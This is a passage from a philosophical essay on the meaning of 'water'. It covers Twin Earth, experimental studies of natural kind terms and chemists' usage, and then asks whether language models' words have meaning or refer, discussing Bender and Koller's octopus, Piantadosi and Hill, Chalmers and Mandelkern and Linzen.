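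His evidence for a second sense is that tea and Diet Coke contain a higher percentage of H2O than much of the water from city taps and country wells. This is doubtful for tap water, because drinking water normally contains less than 0.1 per cent dissolved minerals, while roughly 0.3 per cent of a cup of tea comes from the leaves. The argument works well enough with seawater, which everyone counts as water and which is about 3.5 per cent salt.

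The philosopher Barbara Abbott has replied that tea and coffee *are* water, but that we use more informative names for them because we care about what has been added. On this view, a waiter who announces "water" and pours coffee has said something misleading but not false. Abbott treats "water" as a vague word whose standard of purity varies with the occasion.

Malt's last experiment is relevant to this but doesn't settle it. Her students rejected "X is a type of water" when X was a liquid like tea, but accepted that such liquids were "only partly water" or "mostly, but not entirely, water". Abbott can cite the sentences they accepted, and Chomsky can cite the one they rejected. Something can be made of a substance without being a type of it, as a snowman is made of snow but is not a type of snow.

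I think Chomsky has the better argument on whether H2O is always water. The liquid from the teapot is not water in the ordinary use of the word, whatever percentage of it is H2O. But every liquid in his example is almost entirely H2O, so the example cannot show that anything other than H2O would count as water. An externalist can accept the tea argument and still say that Oscar's word did not apply to XYZ.

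### A liquid that is and isn't water

Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020), in *Water is and is not H2O*, tested the case of XYZ directly. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each person read one story. In the water story, astronauts land on a planet just like Earth and drink from its lakes. The liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches their thirst, but a chemical analysis shows that it isn't H2O. Other people read about a metal that seemed exactly like gold, or animals that seemed exactly like tigers, but had a different inner nature. For comparison, some people read versions in which the liquid, metal or animals didn't look right either.

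Participants then chose one of three statements: that the liquid is water, that it is not water, or that it is water in one sense but ultimately "not truly water at all" in another.

| Story | Both, in different senses | Is a member | Is not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, same appearance | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold, same appearance | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger, same appearance | 42% | 21% | 37% |
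| Water, different appearance | 15% | 4% | 81% |

Only a quarter of those who read about the lookalike liquid said it was not water, the answer philosophers had treated as obvious. Even fewer said it was simply water.

The story's ending may partly explain why so many people gave double answers. In it, scientists report that the liquid belongs to a different scientific category, but that the difference is "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification". This nearly tells readers that the liquid is water for one purpose and not for another. Tobia and colleagues took the wording from an earlier study by Corcoran, who didn't know their hypothesis, so it can't have been written to favour that hypothesis, but it could still have slanted the answers. When Corcoran asked people only how far they agreed that the liquid was water, the average fell near the middle of the scale, but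 the answers clustered towards the two ends.

In a second experiment, Tobia and colleagues had 182 people rate each half of the double statement separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Across water, gold and tigers, lookalikes scored 4.73 for being a member in a sense and 4.39 for not truly being one, both a little above the midpoint of 4. Things that didn't look like members scored 2.92 on the first half and 5.48 on the second.

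A third experiment, with 456 people, varied the setting. Some read that a university must provide its students with water for a practical science test. Others read that a town forbids residents from making pools of water at home without approval. Those who read about the town's rule agreed more strongly that the liquid was water than those who read about the science test. This makes sense, since a child can drown in a pool of XYZ. The effect was reliable but small, with the setting accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings.

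### Confusion, two senses or several criteria

The participants may have been confused, but probably not through carelessness. Tobia and colleagues had already left out people who misread the story. They then gave a new story, about genetically modified salmon, to 150 people online and 193 graduate students, nearly all at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. Both groups were more willing to call the fish salmon at a farmers' market than in a laboratory. But the salmon study tested only the effect of the setting, and a clever graduate student in another field can still be wrong about a word if its correct use depends on chemists or biologists.

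A milder version of this explanation is that people were speaking loosely, as when we call a plastic duck a duck. Tobia and colleagues doubt this because of an earlier study about a mother who has no feelings for her children. People agreed that she is clearly a mother in one sense but ultimately not a mother at all, and nobody supposes that calling her a mother is just speaking loosely.

Tobia and colleagues prefer the explanation that "water" has two related senses, one for whatever has the familiar appearance and behaviour and one for whatever has the right inner nature. Linguists call such words polysemous. "Book", for example, can mean a bound volume or the work printed in it. In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016) had already used experiments to defend a similar view, which they traced to Kitcher. In one of their stories, medieval writers describe the catoblepas,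 a bull-like animal with scales and a head too heavy to lift. Nothing fits the description, but the reports go back to encounters with wildebeest. People were more willing to agree that catoblepas are wildebeest than that catoblepas exist. But if catoblepas are wildebeest, they exist, so people seem to have relied on the description when judging whether catoblepas exist and on the history of the word when judging whether they are wildebeest.

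The remaining explanation is that "water" has a single meaning that draws on several criteria. "Healthy" seems to work like this. Orange juice is high in both vitamins and sugar, and we may call it healthy in one conversation and not in another because we weigh the two differently, without using two senses of the word. XYZ would then be a borderline case. Three experiments in *Reports from Twin Earth* (Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, 2019) support this explanation. Ordinary speakers treated both appearance and underlying nature as central, and the more a new sample resembled the standard ones, the more willing they were to include it. Two sharply defined senses would not obviously produce this gradual pattern.

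James Genone and Tania Lombrozo reached a similar conclusion in 2012 about reference in general. In their two experiments, individual people relied on both descriptions and causal history. This rules out explaining an even split between two answers simply as half the population using descriptions and the other half using causal history. They proposed a hybrid theory of reference, in which both factors help determine what a word stands for. Their finding is consistent with a word having one meaning with several criteria, but also with each speaker having two senses of the word.

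To tell whether "water" has two senses or the liquid is a borderline case of one, Tobia and colleagues suggest asking people about a man who is five feet eleven. He is a borderline case of "tall", which presumably has only one relevant sense. If people also accept the double statement about his height, their accepting it about the liquid is not evidence that "water" has two senses.

The later study *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) reports an online experiment in which 600 participants read about newly discovered samples that were superficially identical to a familiar kind but differed in deep structure. The researchers used three sets of questions to test whether participants counted the samples as members of the kind. The answers did not fit the two-sense view, but were consistent with the view that underlying nature is the only criterion, which is roughly what Putnam would have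 predicted.

These results are hard to reconcile unless people's answers about XYZ depend a good deal on how the question is asked. A similar problem has come up in research on proper names. Toorman and Haukioja, in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, tested the stories that researchers had long used to find out how people think names refer, and concluded that the answers had never reflected this. Cohnitz and Haukioja, in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, add that it is far from clear which kinds of variation in people's answers would count against externalism. Somebody who calls XYZ water might be using the word in a different sense, or might be misapplying it.

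The experiments make it unlikely that most speakers go by appearance alone, since few people said the lookalike liquid was simply water. The experiments don't settle whether the rest have two senses of "water" or one sense with several criteria.

### What chemists do with the word

Chemists are the people most likely to use "water" in two ways. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, suggest that chemists use the word at work for a substance with a certain inner nature, and at home for whatever has the familiar surface properties. Other people may have only the everyday use, in which case the word is ambiguous for chemists but not for them.

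Mazzuca and colleagues asked 48 laypeople and 62 chemists whether various sentences about water were acceptable. The two groups were equally willing to say that a given kind of water "is a type of water", but the chemists were more willing to say that it "is only partly water". In a second version, with 46 laypeople and 49 chemists, the chemists were also more willing to call the liquids "mostly, but not entirely, water". Someone who accepts that lake water is both a type of water and only partly water is probably using the word in two senses, one for the familiar category and the other for the pure compound.

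However, the chemists may have known more about what else is in the lake. Someone who has never thought about dissolved salts has no reason to say that lake water is only partly water, even if he understands the word in the stricter sense. The chemists were also better educated on average, as Mazzuca and colleagues acknowledge.

Mazzuca and colleagues also found that laypeople rated "H2O" as more abstract than "water", whereas chemists rated the two as equally concrete. They reason that there should be no difference if both expressions stand for the same thing. The result is weaker evidence than they think, because two names for one thing can strike people very differently, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" do. The ratings show, unsurprisingly, that chemists are familiar with the formula.

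If chemists do use "water" in two ways, an externalist can accept most of what Chomsky and Pietroski say about the everyday use. In a chemistry lesson, what counts as water depends on its composition, and "water is H2O" is true. In a kitchen, it may depend on source and purpose. Soames's distinction between the liquid and the substance in all its forms allows for more than one use, but *Is H20 a Liquid* warns against inventing a new sense for every exception.

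This reply creates a problem for Putnam, because his argument is about Oscar, who never had a chemistry lesson. If the use of "water" that excludes XYZ belongs to chemistry, Oscar may not have used the word that way.

Putnam gets some support from psychologists who study essentialism, the tendency to believe that members of a kind share a hidden nature. They think people can have a "placeholder" for this nature long before they know what it is. When researchers told preschool children about a kangaroo that grew up among goats, the children said it would be good at hopping, not climbing, even though they knew nothing about genes. Oscar could likewise have assumed that water had some inner nature and intended his word to refer to whatever had it.

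For water, though, schooling seems to matter. Edouard Machery and colleagues gave people in ten countries a story about a newly discovered liquid that looked, smelled and tasted just like water but had a different chemical structure. People with more education were more inclined to judge by structure whether the liquid was water. Americans were also more inclined to do this than Indians and Indonesians, although in a story about lemons that come to resemble oranges, Indians and Indonesians relied more on inner nature. If everyone learned the stricter use of "water" along with the word, education should make less difference than this. Oscar may have had the beginnings of such a use, but chemistry lessons seem to strengthen it a good deal and may create it in some people.

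If so, the discovery of water's composition probably changed the meaning of "water" by adding a use in which composition determines what counts as water. Chemists adopted this use, and schools passed it on, more or less firmly, to many other people. The everyday use continued alongside it. This differs from what happened to "planet", whose older use died out among astronomers, and from Field's refinement, which narrows what a word stands for. Piantadosi and Hill's remark that people "revised their reference" would then be right about the chemists' use but wrong about the everyday use, which Oscar shares with anyone who asks for a glass of water today.

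## The argument from water to language models

Piantadosi and Hill bring up water while replying to an argument that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made that argument with a story about an octopus. ("NLU" is short for natural language understanding.)

### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

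The octopus handles small talk well because its replies only have to make sense as text. It runs into trouble when A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus couldn't build the catapult even if it had the materials, because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But it may have noticed that B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A mentioned ropes and nails, so it can send that. A may be happy with the answer, but Bender and Koller say that she alone gives it meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful answer, and A would discover the deception if she survived long enough.

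Bender and Koller gave the problem of the bear and the sticks to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its output was "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears and can explain how to build a catapult, so training on text has led to much better answers than the story suggests. But even if the octopus gave better answers, it couldn't tell which object was the coconut if someone put a coconut, a mango and a coil of rope in front of it.

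Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Text contains the expressions but not the intents, so they conclude that no amount of text is enough to learn the relation. They give the example of a model that has read all the Java programs on GitHub but has never seen what any of them does when it runs. They think it would be unfair to ask this model to run a program, and that a model that has only read English is in the same position when we ask it about the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) takes their octopus story to suggest that the octopus's messages have no meaning of their own, only the meaning that people read into them.

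### The answer from water

Piantadosi and Hill object that the octopus story assumes that meaning depends on reference and doesn't show it. They compare the octopus to people who didn't know that water is H2O and so couldn't have picked it out by its composition. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but it knows other things about coconuts. We can write out their argument like this:

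1. The meaning of a concept is largely its conceptual role.
2. "Water" had a conceptual role before anyone knew what water consists of.
3. So "water" already had some meaning, and the discovery enriched it.
4. Language models have part of the conceptual role that our words have for us.
5. So language models have part of the meaning.
6. Training that adds to the role, for example with images, enriches the meaning further.

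Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model that learns to predict text can acquire some of the role because people use their concepts when they write, so their texts contain clues to how those concepts are connected. Likewise, someone could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces them. Piantadosi and Hill also mention AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It was never shown a zinc ion, but it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

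*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence is about similarity, whereas conceptual role semantics has traditionally required inference as well. A model might represent "ice" and "water" as similar without being able to infer that ice will turn into water in a warm room. But Piantadosi and Hill also cite models that answer factual questions and solve reasoning problems, and models have become far better at both since 2022. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, adds that most models are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text, so they can't be recalling all their inferences from it. The claim that models have part of the conceptual role therefore seems well supported, at least for links between words.

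Even if meaning is largely conceptual role, part of a role might not provide part of a meaning, just as half a key doesn't half open a door. The water example is meant to address this worry. In 1750 the concept of water lacked links that chemists now consider central, but it was still meaningful.

### Children, chemists and angels

The blogger Scott Alexander used water to make a similar point in *Meaningful* (2019), a short comic dialogue. In the dialogue, an AI has written a sentence about boys who splash water at each other until they are sopping wet. One child is impressed that the AI understands what water is. Another says that it knows only relationships between words and has no idea how it feels to be wet.

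Two chemists are listening. One of them says that the children don't understand water either. They know that a clear, shiny look goes with a cold, wet feel and a refreshing taste, but these are only relationships between sensations, and the children know nothing about H2O. The other chemist wonders whether chemists are any better off, since there must be quantum fields or something even deeper beneath the chemistry. Two angels then discuss how little the chemists grasp, using words that Alexander prints in an angelic script because no human language has them. Finally God, alone in the highest heaven, admires the pretty patterns that his cellular automaton is producing. (A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change according to simple rules.)

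In a comment below the dialogue, Alexander says he meant to argue against the idea that one form of knowledge is purely formal until something connects it to "the Real Thing". He thinks language, sensation and chemistry are each internally consistent and correspond to one another in certain ways. In his view, we can understand any of them on its own terms and also understand how it relates to the others.

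The dialogue is a good reply to the claim that a system understands nothing if it misses a deeper level, since we presumably miss some too. But the second child could still object that the AI has only read about things like water, whereas H2O makes her wet when someone throws a bucket of water at her, even if she has never heard of H2O.

One reader of the dialogue suggested a more practical difference. GPT-2 could treat an arithmetic textbook only as more English to imitate, not as instructions to follow. That was a fair criticism in 2019, but current models can often follow a written description of a method they have not seen before. They use the text's content rather than just imitating its style, though the method and the result may both still be words.

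Alexander's ladder could also extend below the AI, to the keyboard of an old mobile phone, which suggests "water" after "drinking" and can do nothing else with the word. The AI might say that the keyboard doesn't understand water, and someone defending the keyboard could reply that, by the children's standards, the AI doesn't either. At some point this reply has to fail, or everything that produces the word "water" understands it.

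### Adding to a meaning and starting one

Oscar's word "water" may have got its meaning from his dealings with rivers and wells, from its links to his other concepts, or from what people intended to communicate with it. Chemists' later discovery is compatible with all three possibilities. The water case therefore shows that a concept that already has meaning can gain more, but not where its original meaning came from.

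Bender and Koller use an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. A person who knows no Chinese can't learn the language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. A new entry enriches a word's meaning for someone who reads Chinese, but gives this person only another row of shapes to look at.

They also cite research on how children start learning language. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't pick up German from it, according to a remark in a 1976 study. Toddlers learn the name of an object when an adult is attending to it with them, but not when someone behind a screen says the name. So contact with other people seems to matter a good deal when children learn their first words, but this doesn't show that every possible learner has to start the same way.

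Piantadosi and Hill can answer that the theory of conceptual role, not the water example, explains how meaning starts. On that theory, a symbol begins to mean "and" once it combines with symbols for "true" and "false" in the right way. In earlier work, Piantadosi described how a learner that starts without logic, lists or numbers could acquire them by finding internal states that interact as they do. If this is right, such a learner doesn't need an earlier meaning to build on.

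That is plausible for logic and numbers, which are arguably all structure, but water is a substance in the world. Akhil Ramidi and Kevin Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, propose an account that might cover water too. People write "mountain" near "trail" because they find mountains and trails together, and presumably they write "water" near "thirst" for the same reason. The pattern in the text then has a cause in the world, although that cause works through the writers. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that a language model's words are meaningful if they have the right patterns and the patterns have the right causes. They admit that they don't have space to defend this in detail.

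Both replies depend on a theory of meaning, and we can't tell from the history of water whether that theory is correct. Someone who already thinks meaning is largely conceptual role can use the water case to explain how meaning grows, but someone who thinks it comes from contact or from intentions can accept the whole history and still deny that the octopus's words mean anything.

### Heaps

Piantadosi and Hill write that the concept of water made "no hard transition" from having no meaning to having some. This is true of the years between Oscar and the chemists of the 1860s, when the concept was meaningful throughout. It is tempting to extend the point to machines and argue that, since there is no sharp line between our concepts and a model's, the model's must have meaning too. This would be a mistake, and philosophers have known a famous example of it since antiquity:

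1. A million grains of sand make a heap.
2. If some number of grains make a heap, then one grain fewer also makes a heap.
3. So a single grain makes a heap.

This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Both premises look true, but the conclusion is absurd. The same argument works for many other words. *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (Graff 1997) gives an example with "thin". A man who weighs 100 pounds is thin, and a thin man who gains an ounce is still thin. If we apply the second premise 6,400 times, we conclude that a man who weighs 500 pounds is thin.

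As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* reports, most theorists think that something in the argument is defective and that we can find out what. The usual suspect is the premise that one grain or one ounce never makes a difference. But Graff points out that giving it up does not solve the paradox by itself, presumably because one still has to explain why it seemed so obviously true. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists three popular theories, which explain the matter differently:

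- The epistemic theory holds that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap, but we can't know what it is.
- The degree theory holds that truth comes in degrees, so each grain we remove makes "this is a heap" slightly less true.
- Supervaluationism uses rules like the ones Field used for "mass". A sentence is true if it is true wherever we might reasonably draw the line. Every such line separates some heap from a collection with one grain fewer, so the premise about one grain is false, even though no particular place is *the* place.

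None of these theories implies that a single grain is a heap. Likewise, we could remove the links in a chemist's concept of water one at a time until only the link to "drinking" remained, which is the only one the phone keyboard has. It might be hard to say which link made the difference, but this wouldn't show that the keyboard means anything by "water".

However, Piantadosi and Hill say that "water" had meaning all along because it had a conceptual role, so their argument doesn't rely on the lack of a sharp line. They could also point out that their conclusion is about having *some* meaning. A grain of sand isn't a heap, but it is some sand. If meaning is like sand, a system with a little of the conceptual role has a little of the meaning, and there is no threshold to reach.

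This is a good reply, but it makes the conclusion weaker than it sounded. On this view the phone keyboard also has a tiny amount of meaning, so showing that a language model has some doesn't show much. If a system instead needs a certain amount of the role before its words mean anything, as a heap needs enough grains, we have to ask whether models have enough. Søgaard takes roughly this position, holding that a system must cover a sizeable share of our everyday concepts to count as grasping how sentences follow from one another. There is no exact cut-off, but two pairs of words, "dog" with "Hund" and "cat" with "Katze", are clearly not an English–German dictionary. Language models cover nearly everything that people write about, so by this standard they are well above the borderline.

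The comparison with heaps is too simple in one respect, because heaps vary only in size and arrangement. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that grounding, the connection between a system's words and the world, also comes in degrees but has three types. The functional type concerns the role of the system's internal states, and the other two are social and causal. The paper concludes that language models have "a decent functional, a weak social, and an indirect causal grounding". A system can therefore have much of one type and hardly any of another, so it may be misleading to place Oscar and a language model on a single scale.

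### What Oscar could do with water

The most serious difference between the two cases that Piantadosi and Hill compare is that Oscar could pick out water, while the octopus has no way of picking out a coconut. Oscar could not have identified water by its chemical composition, but he had plenty of other ways, such as going to the well, looking into the bucket and taking a sip.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) states the objection strongly. When a person writes about snow, her brain states have systematic causal connections to snow itself, not only to descriptions of it. People connected words to things by perceiving, acting and dealing with one another, and their texts contain the results. A language model adds nothing to these connections and can only lose some of them, as it does when it makes things up.

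But contact with a thing is not enough to give meaning to a word for it. The octopus lives in the sea, so it has had more contact with water than Oscar ever did. Yet if A writes that she has run out of water, the octopus has no idea that her word stands for the stuff around it. Oscar had connected his contact with water to the word. Bender and Koller describe a model with the same gap as the octopus. It has read a lot of English and has separately seen a lot of photographs, but nobody has told it which words go with which pictures. Then someone shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping.

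Ramidi and Scharp think the octopus could close this gap by itself if it had a camera. It would work roughly like this:

1. The octopus represents each word by a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar lists.
2. It does the same for what it sees through the camera.
3. It tries out many ways of converting one set of lists into the other, until it finds one that makes the two patterns match.
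4. It uses the match to identify some of the islanders' words.
5. It converts the list for "coconut" into a picture, even though it has never seen a coconut.

The idea depends on words and pictures having similar patterns, which several research groups have found to some extent. Ramidi and Scharp themselves give reasons for caution. Some of the match may come from using similar methods to turn words and pictures into numbers. Photographs are also less neutral than they look, because people design cameras to record the light human eyes can see. And an octopus on the sea bed would need to photograph enough of the things the islanders talk about. Still, if the procedure can work even in principle, text contains more information about what words stand for than the original story allows.

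Another reply is that many words have meaning although nobody has ever had contact with what they stand for. Piantadosi and Hill mention "aphid-sized accordion" and "king of San Francisco". There is no such king, but we can work out that he would probably live in the Presidio, a large park in the city. Ramidi and Scharp add that, although dragons don't exist, "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English as in Portuguese, where it is close to the words for "serpent" and "monster".

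These examples show that a word can have meaning without a referent, but not that a whole language could. We understand "aphid-sized accordion" because we understand "aphid" and "accordion", and people have encountered aphids and accordions. The examples also damage Bender and Koller's argument less than they seem to, because Bender and Koller tie meaning to communicative intents, which they explicitly say can be about something abstract, such as a bank account, or about an imaginary world.

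The reply is stronger for terms like "prime number", which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists with "justice" and "quark" as concepts that perception doesn't directly ground. It is hard to say what contact with a prime number would be, or what a mathematician has that a system with the term's complete conceptual role would lack. So a model might have everything it needs to understand "prime number" but only part of what it needs to understand "water".

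People who lack a sense are another challenge to the idea that meaning requires contact. A person blind from birth knows what water is, and Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, became a successful writer. But a blind person can feel and taste water, and Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, points out that Keller had touch, taste, smell and the sense of her own body. Her case in fact supports the idea that meaning requires contact, because by her own account she grasped what words were when her teacher held one of her hands under a pump and spelled "water" into the other.

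Chalmers knows of nobody who has lacked every sense from birth, and he thinks such a person would probably never learn to think. He therefore asks whether some other being could think without ever having had any senses. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna raised a related question with his floating man, who comes into existence in empty air, sees nothing, and has his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna held that the man would still be sure that he existed. Chalmers imagines an AI system with no senses that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. He finds nothing impossible in this, and he concludes that thinking as such doesn't require sensing.

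"Water" is a harder case than arithmetic because, as Chalmers accepts, having the concept probably requires some connection to water. A thinker with no input could at best have a description, such as the stuff with certain characteristics that is found around here. If it could also receive sentences, it could learn about water from them, as people learn about a politician from the newspapers, and Chalmers thinks the language community would then supply the connection. It still wouldn't fully understand words for sensations. Chalmers compares it to Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black and white room. She can use the word "red" correctly, but she doesn't fully understand it until she sees something red.

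The concept of water seems to be partly sensory, like the concept of red, and partly not, like the concept of a prime number. A thinker who has only read about water can know that it boils, puts out fires and makes up most of a cup of tea, but not what it is like to be wet or to drink when thirsty. Chalmers argues that language models' lack of senses doesn't rule out their thinking, but he doesn't claim that they do think. If he is right, a model trained on text can still mean something by "water", though its lack of contact with water limits what it can mean.

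But this only partly repairs the comparison with 1750, because Oscar had the sensory part and we can't tell from his case what would happen without it. The gap is smaller for models that also learn from images. Bender and Koller agree that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with data that connects the text to the world. A photograph of a glass with the caption "water" provides some of what Oscar learned at the well, but not the experience of drinking.

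### The AND gate

The word "and" looks like an ideal case for conceptual role semantics, because there is nothing in the world for it to refer to. Its meaning seems to consist of two rules:

- If you accept *A* and you accept *B*, you may infer "*A* and *B*".
- If you accept "*A* and *B*", you may infer *A*, and you may infer *B*.

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, grant that these rules give the meaning of "and" and that language models follow them. They deny that a model means anything by the word. Their reason is that many other systems have the same structure. Electronic circuits contain a component called an AND gate, which behaves like this:

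| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers can stand for false and true, low and high voltage, dim and bright, or any other two states. The gate may be part of an electrical panel that doesn't represent anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a system expresses "and" only if it uses the rules to join propositions, which are things that can be true or false. They think the outputs of language models never express propositions.

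The gate fits "and" and "or" equally well. If 1 stands for true, the output is true only when both inputs are true, as with "and". If 0 stands for true, the output is true whenever at least one input is true, as with "or". Adding a component for "not" doesn't help us choose, because it swaps true and false on either reading.

Piantadosi and Hill would presumably answer that a single gate fills far too little of the role of "and". They say that a symbol means "and" only if it interacts correctly with others in a wider system. In human speech, for example, truth is tied to assertion. People generally say "it is raining and cold" when they take both parts to be true, and this distinguishes "and" from "or" in a way that a table of 0s and 1s cannot. Søgaard's requirement of broad coverage supports this reply. He uses it to explain why a water clock doesn't understand time and why the spinning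 governor that controls a steam engine doesn't understand speed. An AND gate would also fail the requirement, but a language model would meet it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give another example, which allows for a structure of any size. They imagine people who speak English*, a language with the same syntax as English but a very different interpretation. If their texts were otherwise the same as ours, a model trained on theirs would end up with the same internal settings as a model trained on ours.

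It is difficult to describe such a language in detail. If "water" meant fire in English* and every other word kept its meaning, people would write that water burns, and the texts would no longer match. To keep the texts the same, nearly every word would have to change its meaning together with the others. Twin Earth is a milder case and easier to imagine, since its people in 1750 could have written the same books as ours about a different liquid. But on a two-factor theory, the people of Twin Earth still mean something by "water", though it differs from what we mean.

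Systems that share a role can therefore differ in meaning, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that meaning is *only* role. Piantadosi and Hill say only that role is the larger part of meaning, and they allow that reference matters for some concepts. To show that a model's words have no meaning at all, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need the claim that its outputs express no propositions. They base that claim on a separate argument about speakers' intentions, so the AND gate example adds little for someone who rejects that argument.

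### Some meaning, the same meaning, and understanding

The argument from water could have three different conclusions, and it supports them to very different degrees.

One conclusion is that a language model's word "water" has some meaning. The argument supports this if conceptual role is at least part of meaning, because models have much of that role. The conclusion may be less controversial than the debate suggests. Bender and Koller grant that BERT, a language model from 2018, had "probably learned something about meaning", though they call this an incomplete reflection of the real thing. Søgaard suspects that many people who say that models have only syntax would, if pressed, agree that models grasp how sentences follow from one another, and would object only to calling that meaning.

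Piantadosi and Hill don't draw the stronger conclusion that "water" means the same to a model as it does to us. They say that models in 2022 lacked, among other things, knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's words, and the ability to imagine how their own behaviour would affect their surroundings. A text-trained model has the chemistry that Oscar lacked but not the contact with water that he had, so neither concept is an earlier stage of the other. The talk of enrichment may therefore mislead if it suggests that a model's concept is an early stage of ours, as Oscar's was of the chemists'. No two people's concepts match perfectly, so we can't demand that a model's match ours, but we can ask which parts are missing.

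The remaining conclusion, that models understand the word "water", doesn't follow from the claim that their words have meaning. A sign that reads "not drinking water" has a meaning but understands nothing. Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, proposes that a system has understanding only if what its internal states mean explains how it works and what it does. She thinks language models probably don't meet this condition. On her view, they track which words tend to occur where, and the results look meaningful because people place words according to what the words mean. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that having well-organised internal representations of the world doesn't settle whether a model understands anything in the human sense.

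Models clearly understand "water" partially in the weaker sense that they know some of what a competent speaker knows. They can correctly answer, for example, what will happen to a pan of water on a hot stove. Those answers are enough to establish this without the history of chemistry. The water case helps only against the objection that such understanding doesn't count because it is incomplete.

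Researchers were divided on the stronger sense even before the current models existed. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial way. Titus would probably have voted differently from Piantadosi and Hill, but they agree on what kind of evidence matters. Piantadosi and Hill say that we can't tell what a model means from its training data or design, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. Titus also finds this approach promising, though the studies she looked at had not convinced her.

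## Whether a language model's "water" refers to water

In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge described a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, including that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this can't be right, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he accepts the correction and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh.

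The patient misunderstood the word, but he still had a false belief about arthritis, which is why the doctor could correct him. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the one in his thigh. His belief would have been true there, but it would not have been about arthritis. Burge concludes that even what a person thinks depends partly on how the people around him use words.

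So a speaker with partial understanding can mean something by a word without relying on its conceptual role. Piantadosi and Hill say that "water" had meaning in 1750 because of its links to other concepts. The patient has one such link wrong, but his word means the same as the doctor's because they belong to the same community and he lets the doctor correct him. If a language model can borrow meaning in this way, its word "water" could refer to water however patchy its understanding is.

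Burge thought there was a limit to how badly someone can misunderstand a word and still mean by it what others mean. If someone believes that "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink, we don't conclude that he thinks he has been drinking apes. Proper names seem to require less understanding. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, describes someone who overhears a conversation about Botticelli, takes Botticelli to be a kind of pasta, and can still report that "they were talking about Botticelli". Perhaps the cases differ because the eavesdropper relies entirely on the people he overheard, whereas the man with the fruit drink applies his word to a carton in front of him. A current language model knows that water is a liquid, that people drink it and that it puts out fires, so it understands the word well enough to be above any such limit. The harder question is whether a model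 can borrow reference from other speakers at all.

### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a language model's "water" may well be able to refer to water. In their example, a student called Luke first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a one-sentence article, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved this, but Luke believes the article and texts the claim to a friend.

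Suppose Luke says something false about Peano. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, and he couldn't tell the two men apart, but he still refers to Peano when he uses the name. If ants at a picnic happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked exactly like Luke's sentence, they wouldn't have said anything about anyone. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the difference is that Luke got the name from people whose use of it goes back, through other people, to Peano himself. Most of us are in Luke's position with many words. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions the Andromeda galaxy, which people can talk about without having seen it.

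Applied to language models, the argument runs like this:

1. A word's reference depends on the history of its use in a community, and a speaker needs no particular beliefs about the referent, experience of it or ability to recognise it.
2. The words in a model's training text have such histories.
3. If the model belongs to the community, its words refer to what the community's words refer to.
4. Current models use language much as members of the community do, and the obvious reasons for excluding them are unconvincing.
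5. So there is a good case that a model's words refer.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved the conclusion, but they think they have answered the objection that a model gets only strings of symbols, from which nobody could work out what the symbols stand for. They reply that the strings have histories, which can fix what the words refer to even if the model has no access to those histories. Bender and Koller asked whether a system could *learn* the relation between words and things, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether its words *stand* in that relation. The octopus might be unable to pick out a coconut and still produce a word that refers to coconuts.

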